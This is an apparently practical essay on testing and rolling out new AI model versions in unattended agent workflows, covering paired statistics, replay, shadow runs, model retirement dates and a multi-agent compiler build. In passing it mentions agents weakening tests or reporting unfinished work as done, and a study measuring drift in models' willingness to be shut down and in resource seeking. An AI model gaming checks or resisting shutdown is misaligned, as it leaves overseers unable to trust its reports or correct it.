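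The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main set. On programming and the harder mathematics, comparing the versions often added information, but the amount varied between pairs of models, and for some pairs the comparison made the prediction worse. Combining signals rarely beat the best single signal.

Even the good scores came from questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the multiple-choice scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This is probably because a new model is unsure about hard questions, many of which the old model also got wrong, so low confidence indicates a probable error but not whether the error is new.

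Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they report, the better signal caught 40%, 31% and 29% of the broken answers, compared with about 10% expected from picking questions at random. Only one case showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one answers correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, which makes all three cases look better than they should.

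A team should therefore run its whole regression set at each upgrade. The best of these signals still missed 60% of the broken answers, and many depend on internal values that commercial APIs don't provide. The signals that compare versions also require running both models on every task, so they would save only the grading. This evidence comes from small models answering single questions, so it doesn't rule out a signal that works for agents, but nobody has yet found one good enough to replace the tests.

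### How far an unchanged model moves by itself

Before attributing a lower score to a new version, a team needs to know how much the old version's score varies. Kaplan measures this with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the samples' scores is noise.

His October 2026 instrument is meant to detect drift in a model's disposition, such as its willingness to be shut down or its tendency to seek resources that its task doesn't require. He used it on two small open models and on versions he had altered with harmful advice. Each of 40 configurations answered 180 prompts about self-interest twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by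 chance. On a test of this size, a 3-point drop between an old version and a new one could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

Kaplan also found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is another reason to run both versions over the same hours. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the AI judge that graded them, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge, provided the judge is pinned.

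Each test should also use the settings of the real run, because a change can be visible under some settings and not others. Kaplan trained one model on medical answers of which 75% were harmful. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was 1.2 points below that of a version trained entirely on correct answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A team that tests a new version at high effort and then runs it at low effort could miss a change like this.

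### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple statistic for the effect of an update:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₒₗₔ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from the team's normal work, and *g*(*x*) is the outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *D* is the probability that the old and new versions produce different outcomes for the same request. If their outcomes differ on 26 of 200 test requests, the estimate of *D* is 13%.

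The statistic doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions. As Abbas and colleagues note, it also misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions of the migration agent convert the rounding function but only the old one rounds correctly, the outcome is "converted" both times and the file adds nothing to *D*. Using "passed its check" and "failed its check" as the outcomes solves this, but only where a check exists.

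*D* also includes noise. If an unchanged agent passes a task with probability *p*, two attempts will give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 90%. The team should first run the old version twice to measure how often its own results differ, then compare the old-against-new result with that rate. The rate can be much lower on easier material. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou.

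### Two hundred tasks, old against new

Suppose the company builds a regression set of 200 file conversions, each with an automatic check. The old version passes 160 and the new one passes 150.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 142 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 32 |

The new version breaks 18 tasks and repairs 8. The 174 tasks with the same outcome give no information about which version is better, so the standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the 26 that differ. If the versions were equally good, each of the 26 would be as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The exact two-sided test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8:

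*p* = 2 × [C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 26. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 7.6% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing still helped a great deal, because a test that treated 160 and 150 as results from two unrelated sets of tasks would give a *p* of about 0.23.

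The choice of paired test also matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious. Over 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false-alarm rate averaged about 2%, although its threshold allowed 5%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. For 18 against 8, the mid-*p* version gives 0.052 and the common large-sample approximation gives 0.0499, so an engineer who chooses the test after seeing the numbers can make the difference significant or not at the 5% threshold.

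A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that the upgrade is safe. The best estimate is still a loss of 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no loss to about 10 points. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that tests of agents return a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there is too little evidence to pass or fail a version. That is the right verdict here, and since the old version works, the company can keep it for the overnight run while it collects more evidence.

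The engineers should also read the 18 broken tasks. If six involve money and the new version repaired no money tasks, the exact test on those six gives a *p* of 0.031, which is more worrying than the overall result. That *p* is valid only if the team decided to test money tasks separately before seeing the results, because a search through enough categories will turn up one that looks bad by chance.

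### How many tasks a small drop needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest drop the team wants to detect. Kaplan sets this at 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(*D*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. To detect a drop of size δ, the team needs

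*n* ≈ (2.8/δ)² × *D*

If 10% of outcomes differ between the old and new versions, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 tasks, from (2.8/0.03)² × 0.10. A 3-point drop is about the size of the one Anthropic eventually found from its length instruction. Even with 870 tasks, the test would miss one such drop in five.

| Drop to detect | 10% of outcomes differ | 20% differ | 30% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
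| 5 points | 310 tasks | 630 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,700 | 23,500 |

With 200 tasks and 13% of outcomes differing between versions, as in the company's test, the team could reliably detect a drop of about 7 points or more. Detecting a drop half that size would take four times as many tasks.

Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex agent run at $5 to $15, so running 870 tasks on both versions would cost between $8,700 and $26,000. To reduce this cost, he uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each trial by a rule fixed in advance and stops once the answer is clear. This cut the number of trials by 78% in his experiments. He also condenses each trace into a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. He reports that fingerprints detected 86% of changes where pass rates detected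 none.

Those savings may not carry over to long runs. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, about three cents each, so the tasks must have been short. A changed fingerprint, like the fall in file reads per edit in Vanik's logs, doesn't show that the agent works worse.

Companies have to test a model on shorter tasks, because none will run 870 overnight migrations as a test. Shorter tasks miss the errors that build up over thousands of steps. Regression tests can catch a large drop in quality before the switch, but only monitoring of real runs has a chance of catching a small one.

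### Running the same task more than once

One run per task can mislead because a task an agent completes four times out of five will usually pass. McNemar's test treats each recorded pass or fail as fixed, so it can't show how much the results would change if the team ran everything again. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix bugs, acknowledges this limit and repeats the experiment with one of its two models to see how much the totals vary.

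Running 200 tasks five times each gives less evidence than running 1,000 different tasks once, because all five attempts at a file face the same difficulties. The team should average each task's results for each version, take the difference between the two averages, and count that difference as one observation. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in each task's average, but they don't make the 200 files more representative of the rest of the code.

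In the case where 10% of outcomes differ, suppose random variation accounts for 6 of those 10 points and lasting differences between the versions account for 4. With five runs per task, the random part shrinks to a fifth, and the *D* in the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.06/5 = 0.052. Detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 450 tasks instead of 870, but about 2,260 runs per version instead of 870. Repeating tasks is therefore useful when they are scarce, for instance when an engineer has to write a check by hand for each one. Otherwise, it is better to add new tasks. The few tasks that represent steps the rest of the work depends on are worth repeating in any case, because repeated runs distinguish an agent that always rounds correctly from one that usually does.

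### Replaying recorded work

Once a new version has passed the regression set, a team can expose it to real work in four steps: replay, a shadow run, a small live share and the full switch. In a replay, the new version receives the inputs of a past run. Whenever it calls a tool, the harness returns the result recorded in the old run instead of running the tool, so the test can't damage anything. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that replays past investigations of faults in production systems and compares what the old and new models observed and inferred at each step, and whether they reached the same verdict.

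Zander, in *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation*, applies regression testing to a business with ten scheduled agents. His replay set has eight normal cases, four awkward ones and three in which a tool fails or returns stale data. He grades the decision (send, stop, retry or escalate) before the prose, and rejects the new version for a single unsafe action. He also records which model answered, because Claude Fable 5 can pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Fifteen cases can reveal a gross failure but little else, since a version that makes the wrong decision one time in ten would pass all 15 about a fifth of the time.

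The team must also decide what counts as the same result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the calls, and the calls with their arguments. If the new version opens the wrong customer's file with the right tool, only a comparison of arguments will show it. But that comparison will also flag harmless differences, such as a search worded differently.

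Replay becomes unreliable when the new agent acts differently from the old one. For example, the old agent might have searched the billing code for "round", while the new one searches for "cents". The recording has no result for that search, and if the harness returns the nearest recorded result, the new agent gets results for a different search. Edits cause a worse problem. If the new agent writes a different rounding function and then runs the tests, the harness returns the recorded result of testing the old function, so the new code may appear to pass without ever having been run.

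In a long run, the new version will almost always make a different decision from the old one at some point. If it had a 98% chance of making the same decision at each step, 36% of runs would still match after 50 steps and fewer than 2% after 200. A team can avoid this problem by replaying single decisions, for example by giving the new version the recorded history up to step 899 and checking only what it does at step 900. This tests judgment in realistic situations but can't show where a series of different decisions would have led.

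To test a whole path, the team needs a working copy of the original environment. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds one from a trace. To check the copy, the agent repeats the old tool calls in it and scores how closely each result matches the recording, from 0 to 1. The average score can be high despite an important fault, since a copy that gets 20 of 2,000 calls wrong could still score 0.99 even if all 20 were database tests. For the migration, the team could restore the old commit, the container image and a copy of the test database, then let the new agent run freely.

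Rebuilding the environment doesn't restore the old model's responses. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that doesn't guarantee exact reproduction of calls to a hosted model, and it treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. If the old snapshot is still available, the team should therefore run it again alongside the new one instead of relying only on its recorded results.

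### From shadow run to full switch

In a shadow run, the new version processes current inputs, and the team records its output without using it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a case study of shadow runs with embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. In each repetition of the experiment, the shadow runs found on average 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 departures from policy that isolated tests had missed. The retry faults appeared because of live timing. These numbers come from one case study, but an agent that edits code also encounters slow tools and half-finished changes that a tidy test set leaves out.

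The new version, run as a shadow agent, needs its own copy of anything it can change, such as the code and database. If both versions edited the same billing repository, each would soon be working on the other's changes. The new version also should not have permission to send anything outside.

After that, the new version does a small share of the real work. Engineers call this a canary release, which is different from a canary task. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1% to 5% of use, after running the full set of evaluations on the new model. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5% to 10% for 24 to 48 hours. These shares suit a service with thousands of conversations a day. For a company that runs one migration a week, 5% of runs is only one run about every five months, so it should divide the work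 within a run and give the new version 30 of the 600 files.

The team should write down its reasons for stopping before it sees any results. The thresholds below are examples for the migration, not recommended values.

| Stage | What the new version can change | Stop or roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | It weakens a test or reports unfinished work as done |
| Shadow run | A private copy of the code | It breaks at least five more tasks than it repairs, or any task that involves money |
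| Small live share | 30 of the 600 files | An invoice total changes, or failed compilations per file double |
| Full switch | All the files | Any of the live-share conditions occurs |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop a live trial. Overnight, that has to be a program or an on-call engineer. The candidate must also stay unchanged during the trial. If the team adjusts the prompt halfway through, the result is a new candidate, and the earlier results don't apply to it.

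A rollback should restore the whole known-good version, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) also recommends. But it can't recall an invoice the agent has already sent, so the new version shouldn't be able to send invoices during the trial.

Zander makes his final check on live schedules. The candidate's first three runs produce only drafts while the old model runs in shadow, and any breach of the rules restores the old model before the next run. Three clean runs are weak evidence, because an agent that fails one night in ten would still have three clean runs 73% of the time. The team should keep the old version ready after the full switch and leave the same alarms on.

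### Which steps should move first

A team can move steps to the new version gradually, starting with those that have a deterministic check, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same output. In the migration, the team could first use the new version to rename imported functions, because the compiler rejects a wrong name. Date handling could follow once the tests cover time zones and leap years. The function that rounds money should move last.

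If 400 of the 600 files need only renaming, the company can use the new model for those files and get its speed or lower price on two thirds of the work, while the version it has tested handles the critical code. Dividing the work by type of step is also easier than Sheng and Lu's fallback, because the team knows in advance which files handle money and doesn't have to predict which answers will break.

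Splitting work between the old and new models creates a separate configuration, which needs testing as a whole. The old model may misread a summary that the new one wrote, or depend on a naming convention that the new one doesn't follow. Each version may also need a different prompt. If an engineer finds an error in the morning, the run record should show which model version to roll back.

A team can move a load-bearing step to a new model version more easily if it improves the check on that step. Suppose the company recalculates 10,000 past invoices with the new rounding function and compares every total with the original to the cent. If this cuts the chance of missing an error from 60% to 5%, the step's load falls from 120 hours to 10. The better check works whichever model writes the function, whereas hundreds more regression tests would apply only to the version tested. The company should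 have the invoice comparison ready before the provider retires the old model, because this step will then have to move too.

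## When the pinned model is retired: Claude Opus 4.1 and the short life of versions

A pin on a hosted model lasts only as long as the provider keeps offering the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and shut it down on 5 August 2026. It notified developers on 5 June, 61 days before the shutdown. A company that had built its billing migration around `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` had those two months to test a successor, switch to it and check whether the switch had caused problems.

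### One year of Opus 4.1

When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, it advised customers to switch to it from Opus 4 "for all uses". By October 2025, Anthropic was promising not to retire Opus 4.1 before 5 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it that day and recommended Opus 4.8 as the replacement.

The earliest retirement date was therefore a better warning than the notice, because a team could have read it ten months ahead. A model may stay available after that date. Sonnet 4.5 could have been retired on 29 September 2026, but Anthropic gave notice on 30 September and set the shutdown for 30 November. A cautious team would still plan for the earliest date, because the notices have become short. Anthropic gave 189 days' notice for Opus 3 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7, but its five notices since December 2025 have all been between 60 and 62 days, and its stated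 minimum is 60.

A year of availability also gives less than a year of settled use. If a team spends two months testing a new snapshot before adopting it, and starts testing the replacement when the notice arrives two months before the end, it gets eight months of settled use. Teams that adopt a version late get less. A customer who moved to Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026 had five and a half months before having to move again.

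### The same model on other companies' schedules

Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets its own dates for Bedrock and gave Opus 4.1 five more months. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the model as "legacy" from 8 July 2026, with an end of life on 8 January 2027. Existing customers could keep using the tested weights between those dates.

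That extension has conditions. New customers can't use a legacy model, so a company could avoid Anthropic's August shutdown only if it was using Opus 4.1 on Bedrock before 8 July, about a month after Anthropic's notice. The price could rise from 8 October. Existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without using the model, so a team that keeps it only for emergencies would have to send it a canary task every week or so to keep it available.

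Other companies were less generous. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) announced that the cloud company would deprecate the model on 5 August, the same day Anthropic shut it down. A coding tool can even drop a model before the model's maker does. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that its assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 1 September. By mid-October, Anthropic still hadn't announced a retirement for either. A team can therefore use a pinned model only until the first of the companies between its harness and the weights retires it.

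### How much notice customers get

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | A recent case | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Opus 4.1: 61 days | They fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 92 days | The standard API stops accepting them |
| Google (Gemini API) | "Advance notice" of no stated length | Gemini 3.7 Flash: no earlier warning in the release notes | They go to a newer model |
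| AWS (models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026) | 6 months | Opus 4.1: 184 days | They fail |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a model, the longest stated minimum of the three model makers. Its policy makes an exception for safety and legal compliance. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which it will shut down on 11 December 2026. But on 14 October it gave three months' notice for dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the promised minimum, unless it counts those as specialised models or is relying on the exception.

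AWS has also loosened its terms. For most models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms. Even under the older policy, AWS lists some regions where Claude 3 Haiku became legacy on 10 October and reaches its end of life on 13 November, 34 days later. Customers should check the date for their region.

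Google's practice is the hardest to plan for. In June 2026, Google promised in *Gemini deprecations* to communicate exact shutdown dates in advance, but gave none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 8 October, it announced that requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and those for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a version number in its name and had been generally available for 56 days. Google may have emailed customers beforehand.

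Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar end. On 18 September, Google said that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Forty-five days later, on 2 November, it announced that requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. In June, Google had recommended a different replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A team that spent the summer testing the recommended model but left the old name in its code would be switched to a different model from the one it had tested.

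On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, the company said in May 2026. New access stops a month before the retirement date, so a team can't set up the old model as a fallback in a new project during that month.

An error message doesn't prove that a model has been retired. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, users reported that the model began returning "no longer available" before its announced shutdown date and then started working again. One suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model. A harness that responded to this error by switching permanently to a newer model would have changed the configuration because of a brief fault, when pausing and retrying would have been enough.

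### Losing the way back

Suppose the company moves its billing migration to Opus 4.8 on 20 July 2026. On 12 August, an accountant notices that the new code mishandles invoices dated 29 February. The company still has the old prompt, container image and lock file, but Opus 4.1, the known-good version, has been retired, and requests to it fail.

A team therefore has to upgrade early enough before the shutdown to discover any fault in the new model while the old one is still available. Anthropic took 50 days to explain the complaints that followed its lower effort default in Claude Code. If a fault in the replacement took as long to recognise, a customer with 61 days' notice would have had to switch within 11 days to have the old model to fall back on. That is too little time to run a regression set, a shadow run and a small live share properly, so the team has to start work on the upgrade before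 the notice arrives.

If it can't, the next best protection is a second tested replacement. The company might run its regression set on Opus 4.8 and on one other model that will remain available for at least another six months. The second model can be worse than the first, as long as it is good enough for the rounding function. It should pass the tests before it is needed, because a company that chooses a fallback the morning after an overnight failure can end up using an untested configuration.

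Retirement also means a team can no longer run the old model to compare it with a new one. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of models for continuing and comparative studies among the drawbacks. A team can save the old model's outputs beforehand, and it should save several per task to record the normal variation. But if it adds 50 new tasks to the regression set in September, it can't find out how Opus 4.1 would have done on them.

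OpenAI will shut down `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` on 14 January 2027, which will make one dispute over GPT-4o harder to settle. The obvious way to check Liu's claim of a silent update is to repeat the experiment through OpenAI's own API. After the shutdown, the only independent evidence will be whatever people happened to record.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. This keeps future research possible but doesn't help a customer who needs to roll back next week.

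### Dependences that come due together

A harness gradually comes to rely on details of the model it uses, most of them undocumented. This reliance does no harm while the model stays pinned, but all of those details matter at once when the model is replaced.

Some changes between versions cause an immediate error. Many programs set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers more repeatable. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, so a harness that had worked with Opus 4.1 for a year could fail on its first request to Opus 4.8. Moving off Gemini 2.5 Pro involves more changes of this kind. Google has replaced the parameter that limits reasoning, removed the sampling settings and stopped accepting conversations where the developer has written the start of the model's answer.

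Errors like these have to be fixed before the work can start, but a change in tool names can damage the monitoring while the agent works normally. In September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code in a sandbox, and gave customers 18 days before the old one shut down. The old agent read files with `read_file` and edited them by rewriting them whole with `write_file`. The new one reads with `view_file` and edits a range of lines with `replace_file_content`. A script that used the old names to count file reads per edit would find no reads and no edits. It might then raise an alarm every night or stop raising alarms altogether, depending on how it handled division by zero.

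The tests themselves can depend on the provider. OpenAI will close its evaluations dashboard and its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, 11 days before it shuts down GPT-5. A team using GPT-5 that kept its tests and prompt only there would lose them shortly before it had to move to a replacement model, when it would most need them to check that model.

A deployment can also depend on where its model runs. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app writes that its Gemini processing has to stay in Canada, and that the recommended replacements seem to run only in the US, in the EU or on Google's global service. Good test results wouldn't make those models acceptable. The developer presumably chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it ran in Canada, but the model name in the configuration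 file doesn't record that reason.

### The case for holding and the case for moving

People who want to keep an old version usually say that it already does the job. *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* describes a user's workload of text recognition, data extraction and summaries, none of which needs the model to reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.40 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about $2.50, more than six times as much, so this user would pay more for ability the work doesn't need. The argument is partly about price, though, so it wouldn't apply to a cheap new model that passed the same tests.

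A stronger argument for holding a version is that it means paying for fewer checks. At Bhardwaj's price for complex agent runs, comparing each of the four Opus releases after 4.1, up to 4.8, with its predecessor on 870 tasks would have cost between about $35,000 and $104,000. Waiting and testing only Opus 4.8 would have cost a quarter of that.

Providers give capacity and quality as reasons to move to newer models. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. OpenAI describes its newer models as safer and more capable. Both companies have an interest in customers moving, but the claim about quality is often true. For example, a newer Claude model found the lost-reasoning bug that its predecessor had missed. Old models also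 become out of date. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.1*, the model's knowledge cutoff is March 2025, so when it leaves Bedrock it will have no built-in information about the previous 22 months of software releases. In a migration to a new database library, that gap could cause errors that nobody anticipated when writing the prompt.

Engineers who prefer to upgrade often argue that several small steps are easier to diagnose than one large one. Someone who went from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have met the temperature error by itself, while someone who went straight from 4.1 to 4.8 might have met it on the same day as changes in writing style and tool use.

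Holding the pinned version is the better policy for critical steps, provided the team treats it as temporary. When the team adopts a snapshot, it can record the earliest retirement date and plan backward from it. If it needs 40 days to test and wants 50 days of overlap after the switch, it has to start 90 days before retirement. For Opus 4.1, that meant starting on 7 May 2026, four weeks before Anthropic's notice. The team should choose the replacement partly by how long that model will remain available. Moving the steps with good automatic checks first also gives the team some experience with the new model before the rounding function depends on it.

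### A run that outlasts the upgrade

Retirements and upgrades take effect on a set date, so a model can be shut down or replaced during an overnight run. An agent that started on `gemini-3.7-flash` on the evening of 7 October 2026 could have finished on `gemini-3.8-flash` the next morning without an error. With Anthropic, a shutdown during the run would have stopped it partway. If the shutdown came at midnight, the billing migration would have completed about 400 of its 2,000 steps.

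One solution is to let every run finish on the version it started with. The harness copies the model identifier, prompt and tool versions into the run record at the start and reads them from there for the rest of the run, even if someone changes the team's defaults in the meantime. New runs start on the new version, and the old configuration stays in place until the last run that uses it has ended. This avoids handing a half-finished job to a new model that has to infer the earlier model's plan from the conversation.

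It works only if the old version stays available long enough, so the last safe starting time is the shutdown time minus the longest expected run and a margin for retries. It also fails when the team is upgrading because the old version is faulty, as Claude Code was while it had the lost-reasoning bug.

A stricter rule suspends the agent when a component changes until someone revalidates it, because the team approved only the original configuration. This protects much better against harmful actions, but it can cause long delays. If the migration stopped at midnight and waited for an engineer, the company would lose eight hours. The rule also misses changes the customer doesn't see, such as most updates to the provider's serving software.

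The choice depends on whether anyone can inspect the work before it takes effect. The migration agent should finish on its original version because it edits a copy of the code, which an engineer will review before it goes live. An agent that sends invoices or issues refunds should stop, because a late invoice does less harm than a wrong one. Some agents, such as one that watches a support inbox for months, have no natural end. They would never be upgraded if they had to finish on the original version, so the team has to choose when to stop them. It can stop the inbox agent between two customers' cases, test the new version and start it with a written summary of anything still open.

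If a run has to change models partway through, it is safer to switch after finishing a file than in the middle of one. The new model should run the tests before it edits anything.

### Open weights as a permanent pin

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can keep using them, subject to the licence. Keeping a copy of the weights is the only way to pin a model indefinitely, because no provider can retire that copy. AWS will remove many openly published models from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. A team that uses one of them through Bedrock faces a deadline, as a Claude customer does, but it can run the same weights elsewhere.

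Keeping a model's weights isn't enough to preserve its behaviour. Many operators quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits into less memory. This changes some of its answers, so the team should keep the exact quantized file it tested. It also needs the runtime (the program that loads the weights and generates text), the matching chip drivers, and the chat template, which turns the system prompt, messages and tool results into the single stream of text the model reads. Some templates leave out the model's earlier reasoning. If a new template did this and the old one didn't, an agent could become as forgetful as Claude Code did in March 2026, even with the same weights.

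The hardware to run an open model costs more than the storage. Qwen3 Coder 480B, one of the models AWS is removing, has 480 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 960 GB, which would fill 12 chips with 80 GB of memory each and leave no room for the conversation. At half a byte each, they take up 240 GB and would fill three. Renting 16 such chips at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost the company $480 for a ten-hour night, or about $35,000 for a full month. An open model is therefore affordable for one long run a week but expensive to keep available at all times.

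Upkeep also makes it harder to keep the model's behavior fixed. A runtime that never changes will eventually have known security holes, but patching it may change the output slightly. New chips may not support the old runtime at all. The team becomes its own provider and faces the same kinds of serving faults that Anthropic had in 2025, with far fewer users to report them. However, it can keep the old runtime and compare it with the new one, which no customer of a hosted model can do.

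Open models are also less capable than the strongest commercial models, which aren't available for download, and a frozen model falls further behind each year. For the migration, this makes an open model more attractive as a fixed judge or a fallback than as the main agent, since consistency matters more than capability in a judge. If the company keeps one as a fallback, it should restore it from storage and run the regression set every few months, because an untested backup may fail to start.

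App developers can't choose the version of Apple's on-device language model or keep an old one, even though the weights are on the user's device. The model comes with the operating system, so an app calls whichever version the device has, and a system update can change it. A developer may therefore have customers on several versions at once. Developers can test on Apple's beta releases and record the system version with each result, but only the user can keep the model from changing, by declining the update.

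## Two large builds by unattended agents: a C compiler and the port of Bun

In two 2026 projects, AI agents worked for days on a single program and wrote more code than anyone could read. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C, and described the work that February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In May, Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust, as described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so both men were reporting on their employer's models. Both checked the work mainly by running what the agents had built and comparing the results with something they already trusted, rather than by reading traces.

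### How 16 agents shared the work

Carlini's harness was a short script in an endless loop. On each pass it started a new Claude Code session with the same prompt and an explicit model name, and saved the output to a log file named after the current version of the code. Every agent had its own container and its own copy of the code. A session went like this:

1. The agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control system, forced the second to choose another.
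2. It did the work, pulled in the other agents' changes and resolved any conflicts, which were frequent.
3. It sent its changes to the shared copy and deleted the text file.
4. The script started a new session in a fresh container.

No agent coordinated the others. Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the project for later sessions. One agent accidentally killed the process running it, which ended its loop.

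He spent most of his effort on the tests. Long output would have filled the model's context, so the harness printed a few lines at most and wrote the rest to a file. For each error, it put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. It also calculated the totals in advance so that the agents didn't have to recalculate them.

Claude can't tell how much time has passed, and Carlini found that it would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could compare results before and after a change on the same tests. If the samples were independent, 16 agents would together cover about four fifths of the tests at 10% each, but only about 15% at 1% each, so a team that copies the method still needs regular full runs.

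### GCC as the reference

At first each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite. This division of work failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is one huge task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. The harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, then checked whether the kernel worked. A working kernel meant that Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, at least one of those files was at fault, and the harness recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow the search.

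Suppose the kernel has 2,844 C files, as it does in one common configuration, and Claude's compiler mishandles 20 of them. If each agent uses that compiler on a random 5% of the files, or 142, the sample contains one bad file on average and none in 36% of attempts. (The 20 and the 5% are invented because Carlini gives neither figure.) When the sample has only one bad file, the agent can find it in at most eight more builds by halving the set of possible files each time. The agents start with different samples, so they mostly find different bugs.

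Halving the set of files doesn't work if a fault needs two of them. Some pairs failed together although each file worked separately, and 2,844 files make about four million pairs, too many to try. Carlini found the failing pairs with delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing set as long as the failure remains.

The billing migration could use its old database library in the same way. If old and new versions of the files can run side by side, the company can switch half of the 600 converted files back and recalculate the same invoices. It would need at most ten such rounds to find a single faulty file.

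Comparing results with a reference shows only that they differ, and some differences are harmless. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), an account of testing a compiler for Google's AI chips, reports that simple comparisons at first produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Many came from inputs that an operation was never meant to accept, or from small rounding differences. It says the rate of false alarms should be below 5%, because engineers who have spent hours on one soon start ignoring later alarms. For the migration, this is a reason to compare invoice totals and leave out anything that normally varies, such as timestamps.

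### What the compiler's tests missed

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust that could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites.

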